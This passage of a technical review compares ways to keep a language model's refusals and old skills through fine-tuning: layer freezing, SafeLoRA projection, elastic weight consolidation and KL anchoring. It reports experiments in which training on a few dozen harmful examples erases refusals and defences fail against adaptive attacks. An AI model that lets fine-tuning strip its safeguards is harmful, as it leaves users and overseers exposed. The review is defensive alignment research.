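| Qwen2.5 14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.70–0.86 |

Refusals disappeared in all six models, even in Yi, where training could change only the last eight layers. The damage had moved to the layers that could still change. In Llama with nothing frozen, copying in the original activations at layer 15 had restored refusals. With layers 0–17 frozen, copying them in restored refusals only from layer 27 or 28 onwards. Doing so at layer 21 made almost no difference, so the later layers were suppressing refusals even when they received the original activations.

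A defender of freezing could argue that safety should be measured by the rate of unsafe answers, not the number of refusals. Freezing lowered that rate in every model, and freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network lowered it much less. Of 1,800 answers from the frozen models, 30% matched no refusal pattern but were rated safe by Llama Guard, compared with 7% when nothing was frozen. Two-thirds of these answers contained a legal or ethical warning. One repeated a request for a data-stealing program and added that it "is highly illegal and unethical".

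The reply is fair, and it matters most for OLMo 2 13B, where the rate of unsafe answers fell by at least a quarter, and by far more in some runs. But the original models all had unsafe rates below 10%, and after freezing the rates ranged from 23% to 92%. The original models also didn't respond with odd, half-finished warnings, so freezing preserved some of their safety but not their behaviour.

Lee and colleagues also tested SPPFT on the four models for which Li, Yao and colleagues had published the layers to freeze. After training on 100 harmful examples, refusal rates were between 0.00 and 0.19, about the same as when they froze an equally wide block elsewhere. The original results came from data without harmful answers, so this does not refute them. But SPPFT may have worked there because it froze a large block of weights, and the choice of block may have mattered little. Settling this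 would require training on harmless data and comparing SPPFT both with freezing a random block of the same width and with using a lower learning rate.

Freezing worked much better when less of the training data was harmful. Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 examples, some harmful and the rest from a legitimate task.

| Harmful share | Refusals, nothing frozen | Refusals, layers 0–17 frozen | Unsafe answers, nothing frozen | Unsafe answers, layers 0–17 frozen |
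|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00–0.10 | 0.74–0.92 | 0.78–0.94 | 0.08–0.16 |
| 15% | 0.00–0.02 | 0.08–0.14 | 0.82–0.98 | 0.42–0.66 |
| 35% | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.64–0.86 |

At 5%, freezing kept most refusals and the model still learned the task. Its loss on unseen task examples fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, close to the 1.44–1.53 it reached with nothing frozen. Freezing the same number of layers at the top of the network instead preserved only 2–6% of refusals. This fits the mechanism described above, because training can still change the inputs to the frozen top layers.

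Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can preserve safety when a few percent of a customer's data is accidentally harmful. But in their experiment, 5% was only five examples. When they trained Llama only on harmful examples, freezing worked with ten but failed with 25, so the number of harmful examples may matter more than the percentage. A company with 10,000 training examples, 1% of them harmful, would have 100 harmful examples. Whether the 9,900 harmless ones would dilute their effect is untested.

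### Restricting directions instead of weights

Freezing a weight blocks every change to it, including harmless changes that the new task needs. Projection is a finer restriction that lets all the weights change, but only in certain combinations, or directions.

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, apply projection to a low-rank adapter after training. For each weight matrix, they subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's:

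$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

The columns of V span the directions in which alignment moved that matrix. The standard formula for projecting onto those directions is

$$\hat{C} = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

SafeLoRA compares the adapter's change to the matrix, ΔW, with the projected change, ĈΔW. It keeps ΔW unless the similarity between the two falls below a threshold τ, in which case it uses ĈΔW. Projecting about 11% of layers was enough for Llama 2 7B, while Llama 3 8B needed up to 35%.

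SafeLoRA needs no training examples, but it needs the base model's weights, which a developer with only the aligned model may not have. Makers of open-weight models often publish both models. Choosing τ well also requires testing on some harmful requests.

If V is square and has full rank, Ĉ is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. The formula by itself also does not distinguish a change that strengthens alignment from one that reverses it, because a set of directions includes their opposites. For example, the projection leaves ΔW = −V unchanged, although that change would undo alignment completely.

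In practice, Hsu and colleagues mostly use a faster approximation:

$$C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

where the denominator is the overall size of V. This is no longer a true projection. It weights each direction by the square of how far alignment moved the matrix along it, so it can greatly shrink an update as well as turn it. After training on purely harmful data, the approximation gave slightly safer and more useful answers than the exact formula. Hsu and colleagues also report that SafeLoRA outperformed two defences that mix in safety examples.

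A good part of projection's benefit seems to come from shrinking the update. Lee and colleagues applied a similar projection to Llama 3.1 8B after two ordinary runs of harmful fine-tuning, and refusal rates recovered to 0.88–0.96 and 0.80–0.94. When they instead scaled the original updates down to the same size as the projected ones, without changing their direction, refusal rates recovered to 0.48–0.78 and 0.28–0.70, so changing the direction also helped in these runs. Against two adaptive attacks, projection did no better than scaling.

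Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether these directions are specific to safety. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay along the main directions of V. This preserved more of both the mathematics skill and the harmfulness than keeping random directions did. Directions specific to safety should have affected the two updates differently. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are directions in which any change has a large effect.

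That effect varied and was sometimes small. With three-quarters of the directions kept, Llama 3.2 1B's harmfulness score was 3.66 out of 5 for the main directions and 3.55 for random ones. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, one of the two random controls scored slightly higher than the main directions.

Removing the part of the fine-tuning update along the main directions did not separate safety from skill either. Ponkshe and colleagues tried this on models trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. It reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did, but it reduced mathematics accuracy faster. In the aligned models, the main directions of the mathematics and harmful updates also overlapped more with each other than with those of the reversed alignment update.

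Harmful and harmless prompts also did not occupy separate sets of directions in the models' activations. The classifiers could still recognise harmful prompts well, since a classifier needs only one direction along which two groups differ, even if the groups overlap in all the others.

These results count against the idea that SafeLoRA works by isolating safety. They also suggest that a strong projection will make the model somewhat worse at the new task. They do not show that SafeLoRA fails, because Ponkshe and colleagues did not test its threshold or its weighting of directions.

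### Does curvature defeat projection?

Springer and colleagues make a more general argument against protecting a fixed set of directions. Suppose the first training steps avoid every direction that matters for safety. The gradient changes as the weights move, so later steps may not avoid them. For a short training time t, the change in the weights is approximately

$$\theta(t)-\theta^{*} = -t\,g + \frac{t^{2}}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^{3})$$

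where θ* stands for the original weights, g for the new task's gradient at that point, and ∇g for the way the gradient changes as the weights move. The first term is the initial direction of travel. The second is the bend in the path, which comes from the curvature of the new task's loss. Even if g has no component in the safety directions, the bend can have one.

If the bend pushes into those directions with strength γ, the drift after time t is γt²/2. The loss of safety grows with the square of the drift, so it is about γ²t⁴/8. This loss stays almost flat at first and then climbs steeply, which Springer and colleagues offer as an explanation for why refusals seem to collapse suddenly.

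The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The original model already gives the ideal answers for every alignment skill. An appendix replaces this with a weaker condition, that safety loss rises at least quadratically near the original weights.
- A few directions account for nearly all of the model's sensitivity on safety.
- The new task's gradient starts out almost perpendicular to those directions.
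- The curvature of the new task's loss pushes the weights into them with at least strength γ.
- The loss is smooth, and training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps.

The result depends mostly on the fourth assumption, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ, which they say would take too much computation. Their proof also leaves an error term of order t³. For small t, that term is larger than the t⁴ effect, so the proof does not establish the t⁴ law for early training, where the law is supposed to apply.

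Even if the drift is real, a developer can stop it with a projection that removes the component along a fixed set of directions from every update. The weights then never move along those directions, whatever the curvature. Projecting the total change after training has the same result. The drift argument therefore applies fully only to defences that check for conflict once, at the start, such as choosing training examples by their initial gradients. A projection applied throughout training can fail for a different reason, which is that the directions that matter for safety may turn as the model changes. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this turning, but treat it as a correction to their result.

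Their experiments test only part of the theory. Using 100 safe answers, they confirmed that a few directions dominate the Fisher information. They scored how far each fine-tuned model had moved along these sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning of two small models, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, though it missed the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' method had selected as harmful. With low-rank adapters, the score had no clear relationship to the damage. Training an adapter on 100 grade-school mathematics problems barely changed Llama 3.2 3B's harmfulness, from 1.11 to 1.10 out of 5. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that alignment loss is inevitable.

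### Capabilities are sometimes easier to locate

Freezing has given clearer results for one kind of lost capability. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained language models on Korean text and measured how much worse they became at predicting English and code. They repeated the training with one group of weights frozen at a time, so they could trace any drop in forgetting to that group.

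Much of the forgetting came from the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. Each token in the vocabulary has an output embedding, a vector that the model multiplies by its final activations to get that token's score. In five settings, freezing the output embedding weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31–51% without reducing what the models learned. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network reduced forgetting by at most 12%.

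The cause is an interaction between the training loss and the optimiser. For token t, the gradient on its row w is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \left(p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y]\right)h$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to token t, y is the correct token and h is the final activations. The bracket is negative when t is the correct token, and training then raises its score. A token that never appears in the Korean text is never correct, so every step lowers its score slightly. These pushes are tiny, but they all go the same way.

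Adam, the standard optimiser, then makes them large. It divides each weight's average recent gradient by a measure of that gradient's usual size, plus a small constant ε:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Adam-style optimizers divide a weight's average gradient by its recent gradient size plus a small constant, ε, so a small but consistent gradient produces almost as large a step as a big one. Han and colleagues raised ε from its default of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings only. The typical weight in those embeddings has a gradient size below 10⁻⁷, so the larger constant cuts its step more than a thousandfold. This change removed 39.4–67.9% of the forgetting in seven settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, and needed no original data. An eighth setting was unstable at its usual learning rate, and the range excludes it.

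The lower end of that range is a little high. It comes from three runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which averaged a 43.8% reduction. Over six runs, the average reduction was 32.7%, and the model learned 7% less Korean.

The method works because the new text provides no useful training signal for the rows of tokens it doesn't contain, so freezing those rows doesn't impede learning. That condition often doesn't hold in ordinary fine-tuning. When Han and colleagues trained on Alpaca's English instructions, which use familiar vocabulary, the same method removed only 6–15% of the forgetting. Most of the damage was now in the body of the network. Freezing the MLP blocks there removed 28–45% of the forgetting, but the models learned 4–15% less of the new material.

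A developer who adapts a model to a new language or notation can therefore try the change to ε with almost no extra effort. Someone fine-tuning on English customer-service chats would probably benefit much less. Han and colleagues tested text prediction and some capability benchmarks but not safety, so we don't know from their results whether the change would protect refusals, which use some of the most common words in English.

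## Can elastic weight consolidation work without the original data?

Freezing either fixes a weight or leaves it free to change. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets every weight change, but penalizes changes more heavily for weights that mattered more to the old task. These importance scores are hard to get without the original data, since they are normally computed from it.

### From a belief about the weights to a penalty

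Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived EWC from Bayes' rule. They treat training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Let D_A be the old task's data and D_B the new task's data. If the two are independent,

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

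The first term on the right is the negative of the new task's loss, and the last does not depend on the weights. Everything the old data can contribute is therefore in the middle term, which describes how probable different weights are given only the old data.

For a neural network, that belief is far too complicated to write down. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose centre is the old solution θ*. The Gaussian also needs a precision for each weight, which is high where the old data pins the weight down and low where it leaves the weight free. They use Fisher information as the precision and keep only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which has one value F_i for each weight:

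$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Reversing the sign and adding the new task's loss gives the EWC objective:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

The constant λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. If the losses and the Fisher values are both averages over examples, the derivation implies that λ should be roughly the number of old examples divided by the number of new ones. Outsiders rarely know how many alignment examples there were, and in practice researchers tune λ by trial and error.

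If all the F_i are equal, the penalty is the squared distance from the original weights. This version needs none of the original data. EWC also needs a source of information about which weights matter.

The derivation also assumes that the original weights, θ*, minimise the old loss. This is doubtful for a chat model, whose developers may have stopped training early or finished with reinforcement learning on a different objective. If the old loss still slopes at θ*, a small step in one direction helps the old behaviour and the opposite step harms it, but EWC penalises both equally.

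### A two-weight example

Take a model with two weights, a and b, whose old optimum is (0, 0). The new task's loss is

$$L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a-1)^2+(b-1)^2\right]$$

so new training pulls both weights towards 1. Let the Fisher values be 4 for a and 0.01 for b, with λ = 1. At the minimum of the EWC objective, the pull of the new task balances the penalty on each weight:

$$(a-1)+4a=0 \qquad (b-1)+0.01\,b=0$$

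The solutions are a = 0.20 and b ≈ 0.99. EWC keeps a close to its old value and lets b move almost to its new one. The table compares EWC with no penalty and with a plain distance penalty that gives both weights the average importance, 2.005. The last column shows the old task's loss, estimated from the Fisher values.

| Penalty | a | b | New task's loss | Cost to the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
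| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.005 |
| Equal importance | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.445 | 0.222 |
| EWC | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.320 | 0.085 |

EWC beats the plain penalty on both tasks here because the two weights differ so much in importance. If the weights were equally important, the two penalties would be identical.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a similar pattern in small networks that classify handwritten digits. They made each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed way. With no penalty, the network forgot earlier tasks. With equal penalties, it forgot much less but could not learn the second task properly. With EWC, it learned several tasks in sequence and stayed accurate on the old ones. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC reduces forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits, though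 networks trained with it learn new tasks slightly less well.

A harder test used sets of ten Atari games, scored so that human-level play on all ten earned the maximum total of 10. The agent learned several games with EWC, but never more than one without it, when its total stayed below 1. The agent also had a few weights specific to each game and short-term stores of recent play, so EWC was not solely responsible for its performance. In all these experiments, the researchers calculated the Fisher values while they still had access to the old task.

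### What the diagonal leaves out

The full Fisher matrix also records how weights act together. EWC drops that information because the full matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, an impossible number for a language model. A second example shows what this can cost. Suppose the old task depends only on the sum a + b, with

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{old cost}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta=(a+b)^2$$

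where δ = (a, b) is the move away from the old optimum. Moving to (1, −1) leaves the sum unchanged and costs the old task nothing. If that point is the new task's optimum, the model can have both tasks for free. Diagonal EWC sees only the two 2s on the diagonal and charges 2 for the move. It stops near (0.33, −0.33), giving up most of the new learning to prevent harm that would never have occurred.

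The diagonal can also protect the old task too little. Moving to (1, 1) raises the old task's loss by 4, but EWC again estimates 2. If the new task pulls the model towards (1, 1), training with the full matrix would stop at (0.20, 0.20), where the old task's loss is 0.16 higher. With diagonal EWC, it stops at (0.33, 0.33), where the loss is 0.44 higher.

Raising λ cannot fix both errors, since it would prevent more of the harmful move but also block more of the harmless one. This matters for refusals because evidence from Guo and colleagues suggests that they are sensitive mainly to moves along a few directions, and such directions generally combine many weights.

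### The old inputs hidden in the importance scores

The Fisher value for a weight is

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}\right]$$

To estimate the true Fisher information F_i for weight i, a developer takes a prompt x from the old task, has the original model write an answer y, and calculates the derivative of that answer's log-probability with respect to the weight. F_i is the average of the squared derivatives over many prompts and answers.

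Many implementations instead use the empirical Fisher, which replaces the model's own answer with the one recorded in the dataset. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks*, a benchmark study of networks that classify graphs, defines importance this way and notes that it takes an extra pass over the training data. The empirical version needs the old prompts and their answers, whereas an outsider can compute the true version from prompts alone, because the original model generates the answers.

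The computation is quick. *From Weights to Features* measured 270 seconds to prepare EWC for a 9-billion-parameter model with a large adapter. An outsider lacks suitable prompts, but there are several ways to replace them.

The original developer could calculate the Fisher values and publish them. This is the only route that uses the real alignment data, and it best matches the published experiments, where researchers also calculate the values before giving up the old examples. For a model with 27 billion weights, one 32-bit importance score per weight would take 108 GB. The developer would also need to decide which examples to average over. If refusals make up half a percent of the examples, about CoCoNot's share of the Olmo 3 mixture, a weight that matters only for refusals and has a Fisher value of 4 on them would average 0.02. In the two-weight example, a value that low would let the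 weight move to 0.98, almost as far as it would without EWC. Calculating separate values for safety data would avoid this.

An outsider could instead sample both prompts and answers from the original model. Barbero and colleagues' results suggest that some of these prompts would resemble the original post-training data. If the sampled prompts followed the same distribution as the old ones, the true Fisher would be the same. But they might not, and harmful requests may be as rare among them as in the original mixture.

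Using a public dataset of harmful requests solves the problem of rarity. The developer runs the requests through the original model and estimates the true Fisher from that model's answers. Any answers included in the dataset are unnecessary and could mislead. If another model wrote them, the empirical Fisher would be large partly because their wording is unfamiliar to the original model, not because the weights matter for refusing. Scores based on the original model's answers would cover refusals to the kinds of requests in the dataset, but would probably miss weights that matter for honesty or for handling a medical question carefully.

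One advantage of EWC over training on substitute examples is that poor prompts cannot teach the model new answers, because the penalty always pulls towards the original weights. Poor prompts can still make EWC misjudge which weights matter, which either leaves the old behaviour less protected or hinders new learning. By contrast, refusals mixed into the fine-tuning data can teach the model to refuse harmless questions.

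The new task's prompts are also available, but they are a poor source of Fisher values. Insurance questions rarely elicit refusals, so the values would mostly identify the weights that matter for answering insurance questions. Penalising changes to those weights would mainly slow learning of the new task and might leave refusals unprotected.

Most tests of EWC, including Alssum and colleagues', have followed the first route in the laboratory, with one team holding the data for both tasks. The argument for using generated text or public prompts follows from the definition of the true Fisher, and the experiments described here do not test either method. The lack of original data also makes it hard to choose λ, because a developer can only tell whether a setting is strong enough by measuring some of the old behaviour.

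### Confident behaviour gets low importance

Even with the old data, EWC can underestimate what needs protecting. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace its poor results to predictions that are correct and very confident. For a classifier's last layer, the empirical Fisher for the weights of class k is proportional to

$$(p_k-y_k)^2$$

where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A well-trained model gives the correct class a probability near 1, so the difference is close to zero for every class. EWC then assigns almost no importance to the weights that produce the model's most reliable answers.

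EWC's quadratic formula can greatly underestimate how much fine-tuning changes a model's behavior. Suppose a model either refuses or complies, and its logit for refusing is 5 higher than its logit for complying, so it refuses with probability p = 99.3%. The true Fisher for the gap between the logits is p(1−p), or 0.0066. The empirical Fisher, with a refusal as the recorded answer, is (1−p)², or 0.000045, about 150 times smaller. If fine-tuning shifts the gap from +5 to −3, the model refuses only 4.7% of the time, and the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is about 3.0. EWC's formula predicts 0.21 with the true Fisher and 0.0014 with the empirical one.

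The true Fisher is therefore better but still far too low. It measures the effect of very small changes around the original weights, where a confident refusal hardly varies, and captures little of the steep drop further away. Sampling can lose even its advantage over the empirical Fisher, because the model complies about once in 150 answers, so a small sample will often contain only refusals and give the empirical value. This account fits Guo and colleagues' finding that safety training greatly lowered the sensitivity of refusals, and it implies that better-trained refusals could end up with less protection.

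Liu and Chang's remedy, logits reversal, applies only while calculating importance. They flip the sign of every class score before converting the scores into probabilities:

$$\tilde p_k=\frac{e^{-z_k}}{\sum_j e^{-z_j}}, \qquad \text{importance of class } k \propto (y_k-\tilde p_k)^2$$

A correct class with a very high score now gets a reversed probability near 0 and an importance near 1. In the refusal example, the importance rises from 0.000045 to 0.987. Training on the new task then adds the EWC penalty, weighted by these importance values, to the ordinary loss.

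They tested the method on image classifiers that learn new classes in stages, with no stored images. The figures are accuracies over all classes after the last stage, averaged over three runs.

| ImageNet-Subset, 100 classes | EWC | With logits reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 classes first, then 10 stages of 5 | 5.8% | 58.9% |
| 10 equal stages | 10.6% | 35.0% |
| 20 equal stages | 5.3% | 17.2% |

The gains are large, especially when the model learns half the classes at the start, but accuracy after 20 equal stages was still poor. Liu and Chang also trained a model on four tasks that combine images and text. Accuracy on the second task, which asks whether a statement about two photographs is true, fell from 72.9% to 52.1% with EWC and from 72.8% to 66.5% with logits reversal. They measure forgetting as the share of the original gain that the model lost, which was 90.7% with EWC and 27.5% with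 logits reversal. The model learned the final task equally well with both methods. However, accuracy on the first task still fell by about half, from 67.7% to 33.6%.

Logits reversal no longer follows from Bayes' rule, because its importance values don't estimate the precision of a belief about the weights. Some of its benefit may come from larger importance values rather than a better ranking of the weights. If the ordinary Fisher values are all too small by a similar factor, a larger λ would correct them. A sweep over λ for both methods would separate the two effects.

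Language models present a further difficulty. Liu and Chang argue that the reversed probabilities of wrong classes stay small, but these probabilities add up to almost 1, and most of that total goes to the lowest-scoring classes. If 99 wrong classes share it equally, each has an importance of only about 0.0001, but if one class scores far below the rest, it becomes nearly as important as the correct one. Liu and Chang criticise Memory Aware Synapses, an alternative to EWC, for this kind of unnecessary protection. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, some with extremely low scores, and Liu and Chang's experiments don't include text generation or refusals. Their calculation also uses the old training examples and correct labels, so it improves how EWC uses the data without removing the need for it.

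### Protecting features instead of weights

*From Weights to Features* attributes the problem to protecting individual weights. A single weight usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so protecting one that scores as important for one task also restricts others. The paper instead proposes using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's activations into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept.

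In the data-free version, the method first runs the new task's examples through the original model to see which features they use. It then penalises changes in the other features during training. The objective, slightly simplified, is

$$L=L_B+\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_i(1-m_i)\max(0,\,d_i-\varepsilon_s)^2+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i\max(0,\,\varepsilon_p m_i-d_i)^2$$

Here n is the number of features, m_i runs from 0 to 1 according to how much the new task uses feature i, and d_i is the feature's average change from the original model. The first penalty applies only when a feature has moved more than ε_s. The second pushes the features the task uses to move by at least a minimum amount, so the model can't avoid forgetting by learning nothing. EWC is the special case that replaces features with weights, uses Fisher values as the protection scores, sets ε_s to zero and drops the second penalty.

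The experiments trained low-rank adapters on sequences of tasks. TRACE has eight tasks, including summarisation, code and arithmetic. MedCL has ten biomedical tasks. The table gives averages over three runs. "Retained" is the average share of each task's score that remained at the end of the sequence.

| Model and tasks | Method | Score just after learning | Retained | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
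| Gemma 2 9B, TRACE | No protection | 0.564 | 69.3% | 0.379 |
| Gemma 2 9B, TRACE | EWC | 0.584 | 89.6% | 0.524 |
| Gemma 2 9B, TRACE | Feature penalty | 0.580 | 93.2% | 0.539 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE | No protection | 0.607 | 91.8% | 0.556 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE | EWC | 0.578 | 97.3% | 0.564 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE | Feature penalty | 0.620 | 93.0% | 0.575 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MedCL | No protection | 0.667 | 74.5% | 0.482 |
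| Gemma 2 9B, MedCL | EWC | 0.653 | 74.7% | 0.477 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MedCL | Feature penalty | 0.635 | 80.5% | 0.501 |

On Gemma's TRACE sequence, EWC achieved about nine-tenths of the feature penalty's improvement, and the gap of 0.015 is within one standard deviation. On Llama, EWC retained more than the feature penalty but learned less, and on MedCL it was no better than ordinary training. These results make the feature penalty a promising alternative but hardly show that EWC is ineffective.

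The choice of λ mattered more than the choice between the two methods. On Gemma's TRACE sequence, λ = 100 gave the 89.6% retention in the table. In a single run at λ = 10,000, retention rose to 99.1%, but the average score just after learning a task fell from 0.584 to 0.412. The researchers tuned both λ and the feature penalty on held-out examples that included the earlier tasks, which a developer without the old data could not do.

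Two further measurements support the claim that weights are too coarse a unit, but only indirectly. A classifier could tell which of two tasks a feature belonged to from its direction in the activations (a score of 0.87–0.88, where 0.50 is chance), but it did no better than chance on the neurons with the highest Fisher values. The directions spanned by one task's important neurons also overlapped with another task's features 0.91–0.96 times as much as with that task's own features. When features were protected instead of neurons, the ratio was 0.43–0.61.

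EWC, however, protects particular weights regardless of the directions in which neurons write their output. Two tasks could use entirely different neurons that write in similar directions, and EWC would still keep the tasks apart. Comparing the tasks' Fisher values weight by weight would be a more direct test. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did this in their digit network and found that dissimilar tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers and shared more near the output.

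The feature penalty needs no old examples, and it stores only 197 KB per task, compared with 6.5 GB for EWC. But it does need a good sparse autoencoder for the model. The public ones for Llama captured only about 57% of the variation in its activations on these tasks, so the researchers trained a new one that captured about 90%.

The experiments also don't show whether either method preserves the behaviour a chat model had before this training. EWC protected weights only from the second task onwards, the scores measured only how well the model kept the tasks in the sequence, and there was no safety test. Using EWC to protect the original model while training a new adapter also raises a technical problem. One of an adapter's two matrices normally starts at zero, which makes the other matrix's Fisher values zero at the start of training. A sounder penalty would apply to the change in the full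 weight matrix, with Fisher values calculated for the original weights.

### A Fisher-guided method that measured refusals

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, apply Fisher information to the safety of an adapter directly. Their method, AlignGuard-LoRA, looks for sensitive directions instead of sensitive single weights, which in principle avoids the error in the second two-weight example. For each layer, it finds the m directions with the largest Fisher values and collects them in a matrix U. It then splits the adapter's update into a part along those directions and a remainder:

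$$\Delta W_A=UU^{\top}\Delta W, \qquad \Delta W_T=(I-UU^{\top})\,\Delta W$$

The objective penalises the sensitive part according to its Fisher values and applies a separate penalty to the remainder. Two more terms discourage the two parts from changing the same weights or pointing in the same direction.

Das and colleagues measured refusals with DriftCheck, their own set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts. The original Llama 3 model refused 91.3% of the harmful prompts. After learning summarisation, it refused 71.4% with an ordinary adapter and 92.3% with AlignGuard-LoRA. They report a loss of less than one percentage point on standard language tasks.

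Taken at face value, this is an excellent result, but the paper describes the method inconsistently. In the main text, Fisher information is calculated from the new task's loss. In an appendix, it is calculated from "alignment-sensitive tokens", which would require some source of safety examples. Only the first version would be data-free, but it is hard to justify, because directions with high Fisher values on a summarisation task matter for summarising, and there is no general reason they should also protect refusals.

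Other details conflict too. Das and colleagues describe the result as a 50% reduction in drift, but refusals fell by 19.9 points with the ordinary adapter and rose by 1.0 with theirs. In a separate comparison of settings for the second penalty, the lowest refusal drift was 7.4%, which is hard to reconcile with a main result in which refusals did not fall. They also give the size of the model in their forgetting experiments as 13 billion parameters in one place and 7 billion in another.

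DriftCheck is also a weak test of over-refusal. Its harmless prompts are questions such as which planet people call the Red Planet, and a model could answer all of them while refusing to explain how to kill a Python process. The small rise in refusals above the original rate might therefore partly reflect over-refusal.

A clearer experiment would estimate the true Fisher information from public harmful requests and the original model's own answers, then fine-tune the model on an unrelated task. It would compare EWC with an equal penalty on every weight, each at its best λ, and with unpenalized fine-tuning at a lower learning rate. If EWC preserved no more refusals than the equal penalty at the same performance on the new task, the importance scores would not be helping, and a developer could use the equal penalty, which needs no prompts.

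## Does keeping the model's outputs close to the original preserve its behaviour?

KL anchoring penalises changes in a model's outputs, whereas EWC penalises changes to its weights because they may change the outputs. During training, the developer runs the same text through the new model and a frozen copy of the original, and adds a penalty when their predictions differ. Unlike EWC, the method doesn't need scores for how important each weight is, and if the text comes from the new task, it needs no data beyond the new task's. Which behaviours it preserves depends heavily on the text used.

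### How the penalty works

The training objective is the new task's loss plus a weighted penalty:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here p₀ and p_θ are the original and new models' probabilities for the next token, Q is the set of prompts on which the developer computes the penalty, T is the number of tokens in the answer y, and λ sets the penalty's strength. At each position, the penalty compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. With a low-rank adapter, the developer can recover the original model by switching the adapter off, and so doesn't need to store a second copy.

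KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and fine-tuning lowers its probability of refusing a harmful request from 0.95 to 0.60. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{new})=0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.60}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.40}\approx 0.33$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{original})=0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.95}+0.40\ln\frac{0.40}{0.05}\approx 0.56$$

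Both values are in nats, the natural-logarithm unit. KL(original‖new) is large when the new model stops doing something the original often did, while KL(new‖original) is large when the new model often does something the original rarely did. KL(new‖original) is higher here because compliance has become eight times as likely. If refusals disappeared, KL(original‖new) would be infinite, while KL(new‖original) would be about 3.0.

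At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero. For small weight changes, the penalty is approximately EWC's quadratic penalty, with the Fisher information computed on the prompts in Q. KL anchoring still measures the actual difference between the models' outputs when the weights move further, so it avoids EWC's underestimate of how much a confident refusal can change.

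### The choice of prompts

If the penalty is computed only on insurance questions and the new model answers those exactly as the original did, the penalty is zero, even if the model's probability of refusing harmful requests has fallen to 0.60. Adding a few harmful requests may not help much. If they make up 1% of the prompts, a shift of 0.33 nats on each raises the average penalty by only 0.0033 nats.

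*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a guarantee that depends on the same choice. For a score between 0 and 1, the argument gives

$$\text{drop in old-task score}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,H\,\bar K}$$

where H is the answer's length in tokens and K̄ is the average KL(original‖new) per token on the old task's prompts. In the refusal example, which has a single step, the bound is 0.41 and the real drop is 0.35, so the guarantee is fairly tight. It says nothing about prompts outside the set on which the developer measured K̄. It also weakens quickly with length. For an answer of 200 tokens, an average of just 0.01 nats per token allows the score to fall from 1 to 0.

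*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* addresses this dilution by applying the penalty only to safety-related tokens. In its tests, the training data also includes harmful requests from AdvBench, so the penalty applies to some prompts where safety is at stake. A developer whose data contains only insurance questions would have to add such prompts from elsewhere.

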